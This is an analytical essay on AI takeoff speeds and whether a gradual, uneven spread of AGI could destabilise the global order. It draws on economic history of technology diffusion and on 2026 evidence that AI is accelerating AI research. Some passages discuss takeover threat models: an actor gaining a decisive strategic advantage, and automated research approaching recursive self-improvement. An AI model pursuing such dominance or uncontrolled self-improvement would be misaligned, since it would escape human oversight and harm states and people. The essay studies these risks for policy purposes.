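# Hard versus incremental AI takeoff: could a gradual, uneven spread of AGI destabilise the global order?

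## What hard and incremental takeoff mean, and what the claim about instability says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all of the cognitive work that people do. A takeoff is the passage from roughly that level to AI that transforms the economy or far exceeds human ability. One familiar argument about AI and world politics assumes that a takeoff would last only days or months, and that whoever completed it first could dictate terms to everyone else. Another is that AI could spread over years or decades, reach some firms and countries long before others, and still upset relations between states.

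A hard takeoff takes about a year at most, and possibly only days or even minutes, so institutions cannot respond while it happens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes governments having to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings without time for long deliberation or trial and error. An incremental takeoff takes years or decades, and people can see the stages in between.

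How far off AGI looks depends a good deal on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. Language models drafted most of the review's text and the researchers checked it. Some definitions require AI to match a typical worker, and others the best human experts. One sets no tasks and instead requires AI to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The review cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) limits its definition to economically useful cognitive work, and concedes that some researchers reject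 the term AGI outright. A cognitive definition suits questions about power between states, because AI that could do research, planning and weapons design would affect that power well before robots could do manual work.

Behind most stories of hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion: runaway growth in AI capability, because AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. I. J. Good wrote about the idea in the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a simple form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his model as a ratio:

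$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, since success would draw in money and people, and he expected recalcitrance to fall. At a point he called the crossover, the AI itself would do most of the improving. Every gain in intelligence would then add to the effort behind the next gain, so growth would keep accelerating.

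The guide's author doubted this, using Google as an example. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster, and its own staff used it for perhaps 0.5 percent of their working hours, the change would save them 0.05 percent of their time, and their next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop has almost no effect. To reach the crossover, a project has to supply most of its own inputs, which the author found hard to picture even for Google. It has become easier to picture since Bostrom wrote, because AI systems now help write the code and design the experiments used in AI research. How much they speed up that research is still disputed.

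### Measuring the speed

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Hard takeoff therefore covers his fast takeoffs and the shorter moderate ones. The research project AI Impacts points out that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has occurred are vague. Two observers could watch the same events and disagree about the year in which the takeoff began.

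Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to judge takeoff speed by world output instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. "Complete" means that the four years must end before the one year begins. Without that requirement every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles falls within some four-year period in which output at least doubles.

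"Slow" is a strange word for growth this fast. Output that doubles in $T$ years grows by $2^{1/T}-1$ each year, which gives the following rates.

| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even in a slow takeoff, the world economy would grow about six times as fast as it does now. At the current rate of 3 percent, world output grows by about a third in ten years, whereas at 19 percent it would grow to 5.7 times its starting level.

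World output is also a total, so it doesn't show how growth is distributed. Suppose growth accelerates in only a third of the world economy, while the rest keeps growing at 3 percent a year. For total output to double in four years, that third has to grow by about 39 percent a year, and it ends the period with more than 60 percent of world output. This would count as slow under Christiano's test, but it would still be an enormous transfer of economic weight in four years.

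The test can also go wrong in the other direction. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a short online essay, points out that AI can develop gradually and still count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test. Suppose AI-driven output quadruples every year, with no jumps, while everything else grows at 3 percent. For a long time the AI part is too small to affect the total much. Eventually world output doubles within a year, after growing by only about two-thirds over the previous four years.

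Tom Davidson, who models AI progress from trends in computing power, measures takeoff more directly by what AI can do. He uses the time from AI able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI able to do all of them. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of his work, he predicts that this will take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The review compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Three or four years puts it at the short end of incremental takeoff. The estimate deserves caution because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the model's output depends mostly on uncertain guesses about how fast AI can automate research, and nobody has replicated it independently and systematically.

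### Capability and diffusion

These measures partly track different things, since Bostrom timed progress in machine intelligence and Christiano timed economic growth. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI's effect on the world increases over the same period.

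A capability takes effect through diffusion, the spread of a technology's actual use across firms, sectors and countries. Diffusion tends to be slow for general-purpose technologies such as steam power or electricity, which most sectors use and which prompt further inventions in them. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when widely used products contain it and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

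Put the two speeds together and there are four cases.

| | Fast diffusion | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast capability gains** | AI leaps past people and the economy reorganises around it before governments can respond. | Laboratories hold systems far beyond anything in general use, while the economy outside looks much as it did. |
| **Gradual capability gains** | Firms take up each modest improvement almost at once, so the economy changes greatly without any leap in what AI can do. | Better systems arrive year by year, and firms take decades to rebuild their work around them. |

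People who expect gradual gains argue that AI will speed up AI research slightly before it does so modestly, and modestly before it does so dramatically, with each version in use before the next arrives. Those who expect a leap answer that the whole acceleration could happen inside a laboratory, ahead of any deployment. Others again think that hardware, data or diminishing returns will hold the machines back, so that a decade or more could separate AI able to automate research from AI that is truly superhuman. (Two widely read texts from 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, are roughly the fast and slow poles of the debate.)

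The two speeds also affect each other. The slides describe a loop in which AI that automates more tasks has more economic impact, which attracts more investment, which pays for better AI. An economy that is slow to find uses for AI may therefore slow progress at the laboratories.

Incremental takeoff covers the two cases in the bottom row of the table, where gains are gradual. Neither case specifies who gets the technology first. Diffusion can be fast on average but skip half the world's countries, or slow and fairly even. The argument about instability depends on how unevenly the technology spreads at least as much as on how fast it improves or spreads, and a single growth rate for the world cannot show that unevenness.

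### The claim about global order

In a hard takeoff, the danger comes from a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces the reasoning through the statements of people who hold this view. They argue that once AI does most AI research, even a small lead grows by itself. The leader can turn it into new weapons, or into defences that cancel an opponent's nuclear deterrent, and then disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

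Amadori and colleagues contrast this "dominance doctrine" with a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect slower progress and a great deal of automation. On that view, AI may bring unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation, but it does not overturn the geopolitical order. The claim about gradual destabilisation differs from both doctrines. It shares the replacement doctrine's assumption of slower progress, but not its conclusion that the geopolitical effects would be mild. On this claim, instability would begin if a few states pulled well ahead of the rest or one great power gained steadily on another, even if no one won a decisive advantage.

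Global order here means the balance of power among states, the trade and financial system, and the rules and institutions through which states settle disputes. Negele and colleagues suggest that AGI could shift economic and military power, intensify competition between states and strain existing governance. All of that could happen without the order collapsing, since the relative power of countries has changed before without a catastrophe. Destabilisation should mean something worse: war between major powers, a breakdown of trade or finance, or the lasting subordination of many states to a few. Subordination counts, even though a world of dependent states might see little upheaval, because it would end an order in which most governments can still refuse a stronger one's demands.

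The argument that an incremental takeoff could lead to one of these outcomes runs in four steps.

1. The use of advanced AI spreads unevenly across firms and countries.
2. The gaps last for a long time, or widen.
3. The gaps shift income and power from some states towards others.
4. States and international institutions fail to adjust.

Any of these steps can fail. Software travels through cloud services almost instantly, so AI might spread far more evenly than electricity did. If it does spread unevenly, followers may still catch up by cheaply copying the leaders' expensive discoveries. Even a lasting income gap may give a country little power over a neighbour with nuclear weapons. Governments that foresee a shift in power may bargain over it. If each step had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the steps before it had held, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time. The 70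 percent is only an illustration, but it shows why someone can find each step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

The claim is strengthened by the fact that governments act on what they expect. A state that foresees falling behind may move against a rival before any gap in power has opened. Fear of a lasting lead could then cause instability even if the lead would have closed within a few years.

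The failure to adjust is the part of the incremental version that most needs explaining. A hard takeoff leaves institutions no time to adjust, but a takeoff of ten or twenty years would give governments both time and warning, and the argument has to explain why they would waste them. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an online essay, offers part of a possible answer, although it considers a slow takeoff more likely to end well, if not unambiguously safer. In a slow takeoff, very capable AI is at work for years before anything superhuman exists, and it brings massive economic and technological change. Governments would have to use their extra time while that change was already under way.

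## What earlier general-purpose technologies did to incomes and to the balance of power

A gradual takeoff can upset relations between states only if AI spreads unevenly and the unevenness lasts a long time. Steamships, electricity, cars and computers all took decades to spread, and economists have measured how evenly each one spread across most countries. We can learn a fair amount about income gaps from their results, but much less about war.

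A technology's adoption lag is the time between its invention and its first use in a given country. Its intensity of use is how widely and heavily the country uses it. A country can have a short lag and a low intensity, for example if telephones reach the capital early but most villages never get a line.

### Arrival and intensity of use

Most countries have no record of when the first tractor or telephone arrived, but yearly totals survive, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of telephone lines. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption dates from the shape of the growth curve in these totals. When a technology is new to a country, each improved version adds a lot to the range in use, so the total climbs steeply. Later versions add proportionally less, and growth settles to a steady trend. If a country's growth is still slowing toward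 that trend, it probably adopted the technology recently.

The equation they fitted to each country and technology was

$$m_t = \beta_1 + y_t + \beta_2 t + \beta_3\left[(\mu-1)\ln(t-T) - (1-\alpha)(y_t-l_t)\right] + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year $t$, $y_t$ is the logarithm of national output, and $y_t-l_t$ is the logarithm of output per person. $T$ is the year of adoption, and the adoption lag is $T$ minus the year of invention. $\varepsilon_t$ is the error, and $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are constants taken from other research. $T$ appears only in the term $\ln(t-T)$, whose slope, $1/(t-T)$, is ten times as large ten years after adoption as a hundred years after.

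In the 2008 draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn date steam and motor ships from an American patent of 1788 and use the shape of each country's usage curve to estimate when it adopted them. The American curve was already fairly flat early in the data, which puts adoption at 1813, a lag of 25 years. Argentina's curve is steeper and gives 1868, a lag of 80 years. Japan's is steeper still and gives 1901 (113 years), and Nigeria's gives 1959 (171 years). These dates mark when a country's whole pattern of use appears to have begun, which can be later than the arrival of its first ship. Japan, for example, certainly had some steamships before 1901.

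The published study covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds an average adoption lag of 45 years. In the draft, Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs because the method implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention. About two-thirds of the pairs gave usable estimates, and among these the lag was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. This acceleration began long before computers or post-war globalisation.

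Some countries moved up the order. In 1870, Japan's income per head was 42 percent of the average for today's rich countries, and by 1980 it was 26 percent above that average. Over the same period, its delays in adopting new technologies went from being as long as Latin America's to being shorter than those of most rich countries. Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but adopted newer ones about as quickly as the rich countries. But these cases are unusual. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the ranking of countries by technology adoption barely changes from one technology to the next.

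Incomes diverged even though adoption lags shrank, which by itself would have brought incomes closer together. To find out why, Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, added intensity of use to the method and applied it to 25 technologies in 139 countries. Once two countries' curves for a technology have straightened out, the remaining gap in height between the curves, after adjusting for income, reflects the difference in how intensively the countries use it. They compared every country with the average of 17 countries they call Western, a group that includes Japan.

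| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (Western average = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 72 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 30 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
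| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

The internet took six years to reach the average country, compared with 130 for the spindle, but the average country used it less than half as intensively as the West did. According to Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years later than Western ones, while one invented in 1983 reached them only about three years later. By the same estimates, non-Western countries used the 1820 technology about 55 percent as intensively as Western countries did, but the 1983 technology only about a quarter as intensively.

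That trend is loose, since the year of invention explains only 11 percent of the variation in intensity outside the West, and the widest gaps in the table belong to cars and tractors, which are a century older than the internet. The comparison between rows is also rough, because each average includes Western countries and the sample changes with the technology. Comin and Mestieri found that a steady widening of the gap fitted better than a single jump around 1860, although the jump gave similar results for income. If the gap had opened in a single jump, there would be no particular reason to expect a wider gap for AI than for the technology before it.

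### What half the intensity costs

Suppose two countries adopt every new technology in the same year, and one of them uses each technology half as intensively as the other. In Comin and Mestieri's model, once both economies have settled into steady growth, the ratio of their incomes is

$$\frac{\text{income}_A}{\text{income}_B} = \exp\left(g\,\Delta D + \frac{\Delta \ln I}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of income, $\Delta D$ is the difference in adoption lags, $\Delta \ln I$ is the difference in the logarithm of intensity, and $1-\alpha$ is labour's share of income, which they set at 0.7. The lags are equal, so the first term is zero. The second is $\ln 2/0.7 = 0.99$, and the income ratio is about 2.7.

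The income gap exceeds a factor of two because a country that gets less out of its technologies has less output to spend on machines and materials, which lowers its output again. At a growth rate of 2 percent a year, late adoption alone would produce the same gap only if the poorer country adopted everything about 50 years late. A ten-year delay, with equally intensive use, would leave the early adopter only 22 percent richer.

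If two countries start with incomes per head of $27,000 and $10,000 and both grow at 2 percent a year, after 35 years their incomes are about $54,000 and $20,000. The ratio hasn't changed, but the absolute gap has doubled, so a poorer country can match a richer one's growth rate for decades and still not catch up.

In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri simulated this period using their estimated trends in adoption lags and intensity of use. The gap grew by a factor of 2.95 in the simulation and 3.9 in the data, so differences in the diffusion of technology account for about 75 percent of the increase.

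The contributions of lags and intensity to income divergence changed over time. In a simulation that held the intensity gap at its pre-industrial level, so that only lags differed, incomes diverged by 16 percent by 1900, compared with 32 percent in the full simulation. Lags therefore explain about half of the nineteenth-century divergence, and intensity the other half. In the twentieth century, shrinking lags helped poorer countries catch up. Had intensity not diverged, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost back to its 1820 level. Instead, the growing gap in intensity outweighed the effect of shrinking lags and caused incomes to diverge further.

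This accounting doesn't show what caused the gap in use, and Comin and Mestieri say they do not try to explain it. Their measure of intensity covers everything that holds back a technology in a given country, from taxes on equipment to bad roads, scarce credit and interest groups that block a rival product. Poverty is an obvious possible cause, because poor people buy fewer cars. The main version of the model assumes that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. When Comin and Mestieri let demand rise faster than income, as data from the United States, Britain and France suggested, intensity still diverged, at 0.44 percent a year instead of 0.50. So income alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, though weak schools or bad government could still cause both the low income and the low use.

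Countries can stay behind overall even as their use of individual technologies converges. A country can catch up in telephones while it starts further behind in cars, and if new technologies keep arriving, it is always catching up. Comin and colleagues' *Five Facts* reports that within a typical technology, levels of use converged across countries by about 4 percent a year, which closes half of a gap in 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. But more recent inventions have not removed the gap. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, added newer digital and clean-energy technologies to the sample, for a total of 31. The average lag was 41 years, and developing economies used the technologies 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones.

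### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

Rich countries also struggle to benefit from a technology they already have. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and American factories were using it to drive machines within a year or two. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. In a longer version of the paper, David (1989) remarked that people in 1900 might have seen dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Electric motors took about two decades from 1899 to supply half of the factories' mechanical power (David, 1990).

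The reason lies in how factories worked before electricity, which Devine describes in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). A steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use. If the engine broke, the whole factory stopped. Large plants had thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of oil drippers that workers had to fill every day.

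The first electric motors changed little of this. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Some factories then moved to "group drive", in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. The shafts disappeared only with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor.

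Unit drive saved energy, but most of the gain came from letting owners redesign their factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that factories without overhead shafts could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved faster and with less backtracking. They could also rearrange one department without shutting down the rest. To get these gains, an owner needed a new building, a new layout and workers who could be trusted with more discretion.

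Most owners already had a working steam-era factory, and it did not pay to scrap it. Electricity was also fairly expensive until about 1914. Its real price then fell as large central power stations replaced factories' own small generators. This shift depended on political changes that freed utilities from regulation by individual towns. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to general prices, than ten years before. Owners built the new plants when investment boomed in the 1920s.

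The effect on productivity was large when it came. For about three decades, output in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Output per hour of work rose by 28 percent over the twenty years to 1919 and by 72 percent over the next ten, according to Devine. By 1929, about 45 years after their first use in a factory, electric motors made up 78 percent of the capacity for driving machines.

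David and Wright give reasons to be careful about treating forty years as the natural length of this process and applying it to AI. They think the surge of the 1920s needed expensive labour and a strong economy as well as the technology, and that the delay might have been longer if immigration had continued. Sceptics have also argued that electrification and computers have little in common. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends David's comparison against them with further evidence. The mechanism is the part of this history that applies best to AI. People get only a little out of a new technology while they fit it into arrangements designed for an old one, and the length of the delay depends on how costly those arrangements are to replace.

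The mechanism may also explain some of the gap in intensity between countries, although Comin and Mestieri do not test this. American owners rebuilt when capital was easy to raise and workers were expensive. A country with scarce credit and cheap labour would have less reason to rebuild, even if it got the motors at the same time.

### Ding's account of how great powers rise

Income differences affect the balance of power when they arise between countries large enough to compete for leadership. Political scientists have often explained changes in leadership by "leading sectors", fast-growing new industries such as cotton textiles, chemicals or semiconductors. On this account, the country where the breakthrough happens captures the new industry and its profits, and turns them into power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington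 University, argues instead that a country gains economic leadership by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, whoever invented it.

In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding points out that a technology has an effect only when it reaches the people who could use it, and for something like electricity those people work in nearly every sector. A modest improvement in every industry is worth more than a monopoly in one, but takes longer to arrive. Ding thinks the main limit on the spread of such a technology is the supply of people with ordinary engineering skills, so he pays more attention to how a country trains its average engineers than to its most famous scientists.

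He tests the theory on three industrial revolutions.

Ding attributes Britain's rise in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries to the spread of machinery across many industries, rather than to cotton alone, and to Britain's large supply of mechanics who could build, install and repair it. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but fewer such mechanics in its workshops.

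The United States overtook Britain as the most productive economy, though by the leading-sector account Germany should have done so. In the decades before 1914, Germany led the world in chemicals, above all synthetic dyes, and was very strong in electrical equipment. Ding attributes the American rise to firms spreading machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts from one industry to another, helped by a broad system of training in mechanical engineering. Electricity came too late to explain the American rise, since David and Wright date its big contribution to the 1920s.

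The third case is Japan's failure to overtake the United States. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) recalls that policymakers in Washington in the 1980s feared Japan would do so through its dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan did win those industries for a time, but Ding argues that computers spread more widely through the American economy, where universities trained far more people in software and computing.

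Three cases are few for a theory this broad, and each has rival explanations. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed about twice the American income per head to match the size of the American economy, and its financial bubble burst around 1990. The United States before 1914 had a continent's worth of land and resources, and millions of immigrants. Ding told the think tank ECIPE in 2025 that his book does not completely explain why Britain became a great power. He was asking the narrower question of how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did.

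The theory also depends on picking the right technology, which is easier in hindsight. Someone who chose electricity for the years before 1914 would reach a different conclusion from someone who chose machine tools. David and Wright complain that lists of general-purpose technologies have grown too long, and doubt that history has been long enough to contain so many separate revolutions. If nearly any successful country can be matched with some technology it used widely, the theory is harder to prove wrong than it looks.

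Still, Ding's emphasis on use fits Comin and Mestieri's finding, which rests on quite different evidence. In both, having the technology matters less than how much of the economy uses it. If this holds for AI, the country with the best model might not be the one that gains the most power from AI, and one laboratory's lead of a few months over another may be a poor guide to the balance of power twenty years later.

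### Why armies and navies adopt unevenly

A richer country does not automatically have a better army. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed an "adoption-capacity" theory, based on how much money an innovation requires and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. Under this theory, states that lack either the money or the will to reorganise fall behind.

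Aircraft carriers required both a lot of money and major organisational change. Britain's navy pioneered them during the First World War, but by the Second, the American and Japanese navies had gone further in making them the centre of their fleets. This required officers who had spent their careers on battleships to accept aircraft as the main weapon. Nuclear weapons cost enormous sums but required less organisational change, at least at first, so rich and established powers could adopt them. Suicide bombing, which Horowitz also includes, costs very little but requires a group to change drastically how it operates. Newer militant groups adopted it, while older ones with settled habits often did not.

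Horowitz predicts from this that expensive innovations that fit existing organisations tend to protect the states already on top, while cheap ones that require new organisations give newcomers an opening. Military AI could favour either group, because training the most capable models is expensive, but running an existing one to sort intelligence or steer a drone may be cheap. In that case most of the difficulty would be organisational. Commanders would have to decide which judgements to hand over and redesign units and training around that decision, much as factory owners had to move their machines. A state could lead the world in commercial AI for years while its armed forces ran the new software inside the old chain of command.

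### From a shift in power to war

The usual evidence that a shift in power is likely to bring violence comes from Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017). Allison searched 500 years of history for cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. He counted 16, of which 12 ended in war. He named the danger the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

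Twelve out of 16 is 75 percent, but that figure is much less reliable than it sounds. Even if the cases were a random sample of independent events, the true rate of war could plausibly lie anywhere from just under 50 to just over 90 percent. They are not a random sample, because Allison's team chose which cases to include. Joseph Nye, another political scientist, objected that it is unclear what counts as a case. Britain, the leading power in the middle of the nineteenth century, let Prussia create a powerful German Empire without fighting it, then fought Germany half a century later. This could count as one case or two. If someone found eight more peaceful shifts, the rate would drop to 50 percent.

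The rate also lacks a baseline. To show that shifts in power cause wars, one would need to know how often similar pairs of states fought while their relative power was stable. Great powers fought one another often in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, including when neither was overtaking the other. The two cases that fall wholly after 1945, the Cold War and the rise of a reunified Germany within Europe, both passed without war between the powers concerned. The Cold War result may be due to nuclear weapons or to luck.

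Ding's cases make the link look even weaker. By 1913 the American economy was more than twice the size of Britain's, while Germany's was about the same size as Britain's. Yet Britain went to war with Germany in 1914, having stayed at peace with the United States as the American economy overtook its own. Distance, shared interests, and the kind of threat a rival poses evidently matter as well as the size of its economy. Britain in effect accepted American dominance in the western hemisphere, and could do so safely because the American army was small and an ocean away.

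The slow pace of past shifts may also have helped. Britain had several decades to watch the United States grow and to adjust its own policy. The great divergence between the West and the rest of the world was among the largest shifts in economic weight in history. In Comin and Mestieri's simulation, it came from a difference in growth that averaged only 0.6 percentage points a year over 180 years.

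### What AI could repeat and what it could change

The most important way AI could depart from the earlier pattern is probably by making growth rates differ much more between countries. In the simulation, the income gap took 180 years to grow by a factor of 2.95. The same widening would take about 22 years if one country grew 5 percentage points a year faster than another, and seven or eight years if one grew at 19 percent a year, the pace of Christiano's slow takeoff, while the other stayed at 3 percent. These are illustrations, and no large country has ever sustained growth of 19 percent. But even 22 years would be quick compared with Ding's cases, and would fit within the careers of many of the officials who had to deal with the change.

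Adoption lags should shrink further with AI, since any country with electricity and internet connections can use a model in a data centre abroad. Shorter lags would not by themselves make the spread even. Lags had already fallen to a few years for the internet, and a wide gap in use remained. AI could arrive everywhere within a week and one country could still use it half as intensively as another, a difference that made the heavier user 2.7 times as rich in the worked example.

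Most of the obstacles to electrification have some counterpart with AI. Firms have software, records and job descriptions that still work, and scrapping them costs money. Few people know both the technology and the business well enough to redesign the business around the technology. Low wages weaken the incentive to adopt it, just as high wages strengthened the incentive to electrify in 1920s America. If a clerk in one country earns a tenth as much as a clerk in another, software that does the clerk's job saves a tenth as much there, while the price of running it may be the same. That alone would make some countries use AI more intensively than others, even if all had access to it.

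Unlike an electric motor, AI may be able to speed up its own adoption. A system that writes software, converts old records and trains staff could remove much of the work that causes delays, and would help most in countries short of engineers. The supply of skilled people, which Ding regards as the main limit on diffusion, would then matter less. It's hard to say how large this effect would be. Electrification was slow before the 1920s largely because old factories still worked, electricity was expensive and labour was cheap, and help with redesigning a factory would not have changed any of those.

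AI also differs from a dynamo in who controls it after it arrives. A factory that bought a foreign motor kept it even if the two governments later came into conflict. A company that uses AI through a foreign supplier's data centre has it only as long as the supplier continues the service. Countries that run models on their own hardware are safer from this, although they need the hardware. A country could therefore use AI intensively and, because it depends on a foreign supplier, become weaker in a dispute with that supplier's government. Neither income figures nor measures of adoption would show this weakness.

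## How fast AI is advancing and how unevenly it is used today

In late 2026, AI is still improving in stages that outsiders can watch, and most of the economy is slow to use each improvement. This puts the present in the bottom right of the four-way table of speeds, with gradual capability gains and slow diffusion. That may change, as capability growth sped up in 2024, and at one leading developer it seems to have sped up again since late 2025, this time mostly because AI does part of the research.

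### The pace of improvement

A single test can't track AI progress for long, because new models soon score close to the maximum. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has no natural unit, so Epoch sets the scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without this feature improved by only 6 points a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the speed-up to April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. If the earlier date is right, reasoning models were not the whole cause. But scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so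 the 8-point rate is rough.

Since 2024 the index has risen in roughly a straight line. This is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. A runaway feedback loop should eventually bend the line upwards, but nobody knows whether a point near 170 represents the same gain in ability as a point near 130. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, instead measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a human professional. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Similar progress can look linear on the index and exponential on METR's measure.

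The newest score is above even the faster trend. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A first-generation reasoning model scored 137 in September 2024, and a rise of 14 points a year from there would have reached about 167 by November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was roughly half a year ahead of that trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point, and Epoch's margins of error for recent leading models are about three points either way.

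METR's own tests of public models suggest the same. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A government that waits for clear measurements before it acts may find them getting less clear as the systems become more capable.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

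Researchers need access to an AI laboratory to learn why models are improving, because test scores only show how fast they improve. The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw internal data and interviewed staff during an 11-week investigation.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic has thus made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI.

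AI's own contribution is smaller than the headline figure. If AI accounts for just over half of the extra 0.9, then AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5. At the bottom of the confidence interval, the factor would be about 1.25.

The acceleration is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at the Mythos model, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who track only released products would have learned of the change late.

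Anthropic's public statement in August had been lower, describing the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, which gave a central estimate of just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, but its confidence interval is too wide to say with much assurance whether the true figure is above or below two.

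The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks those models may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

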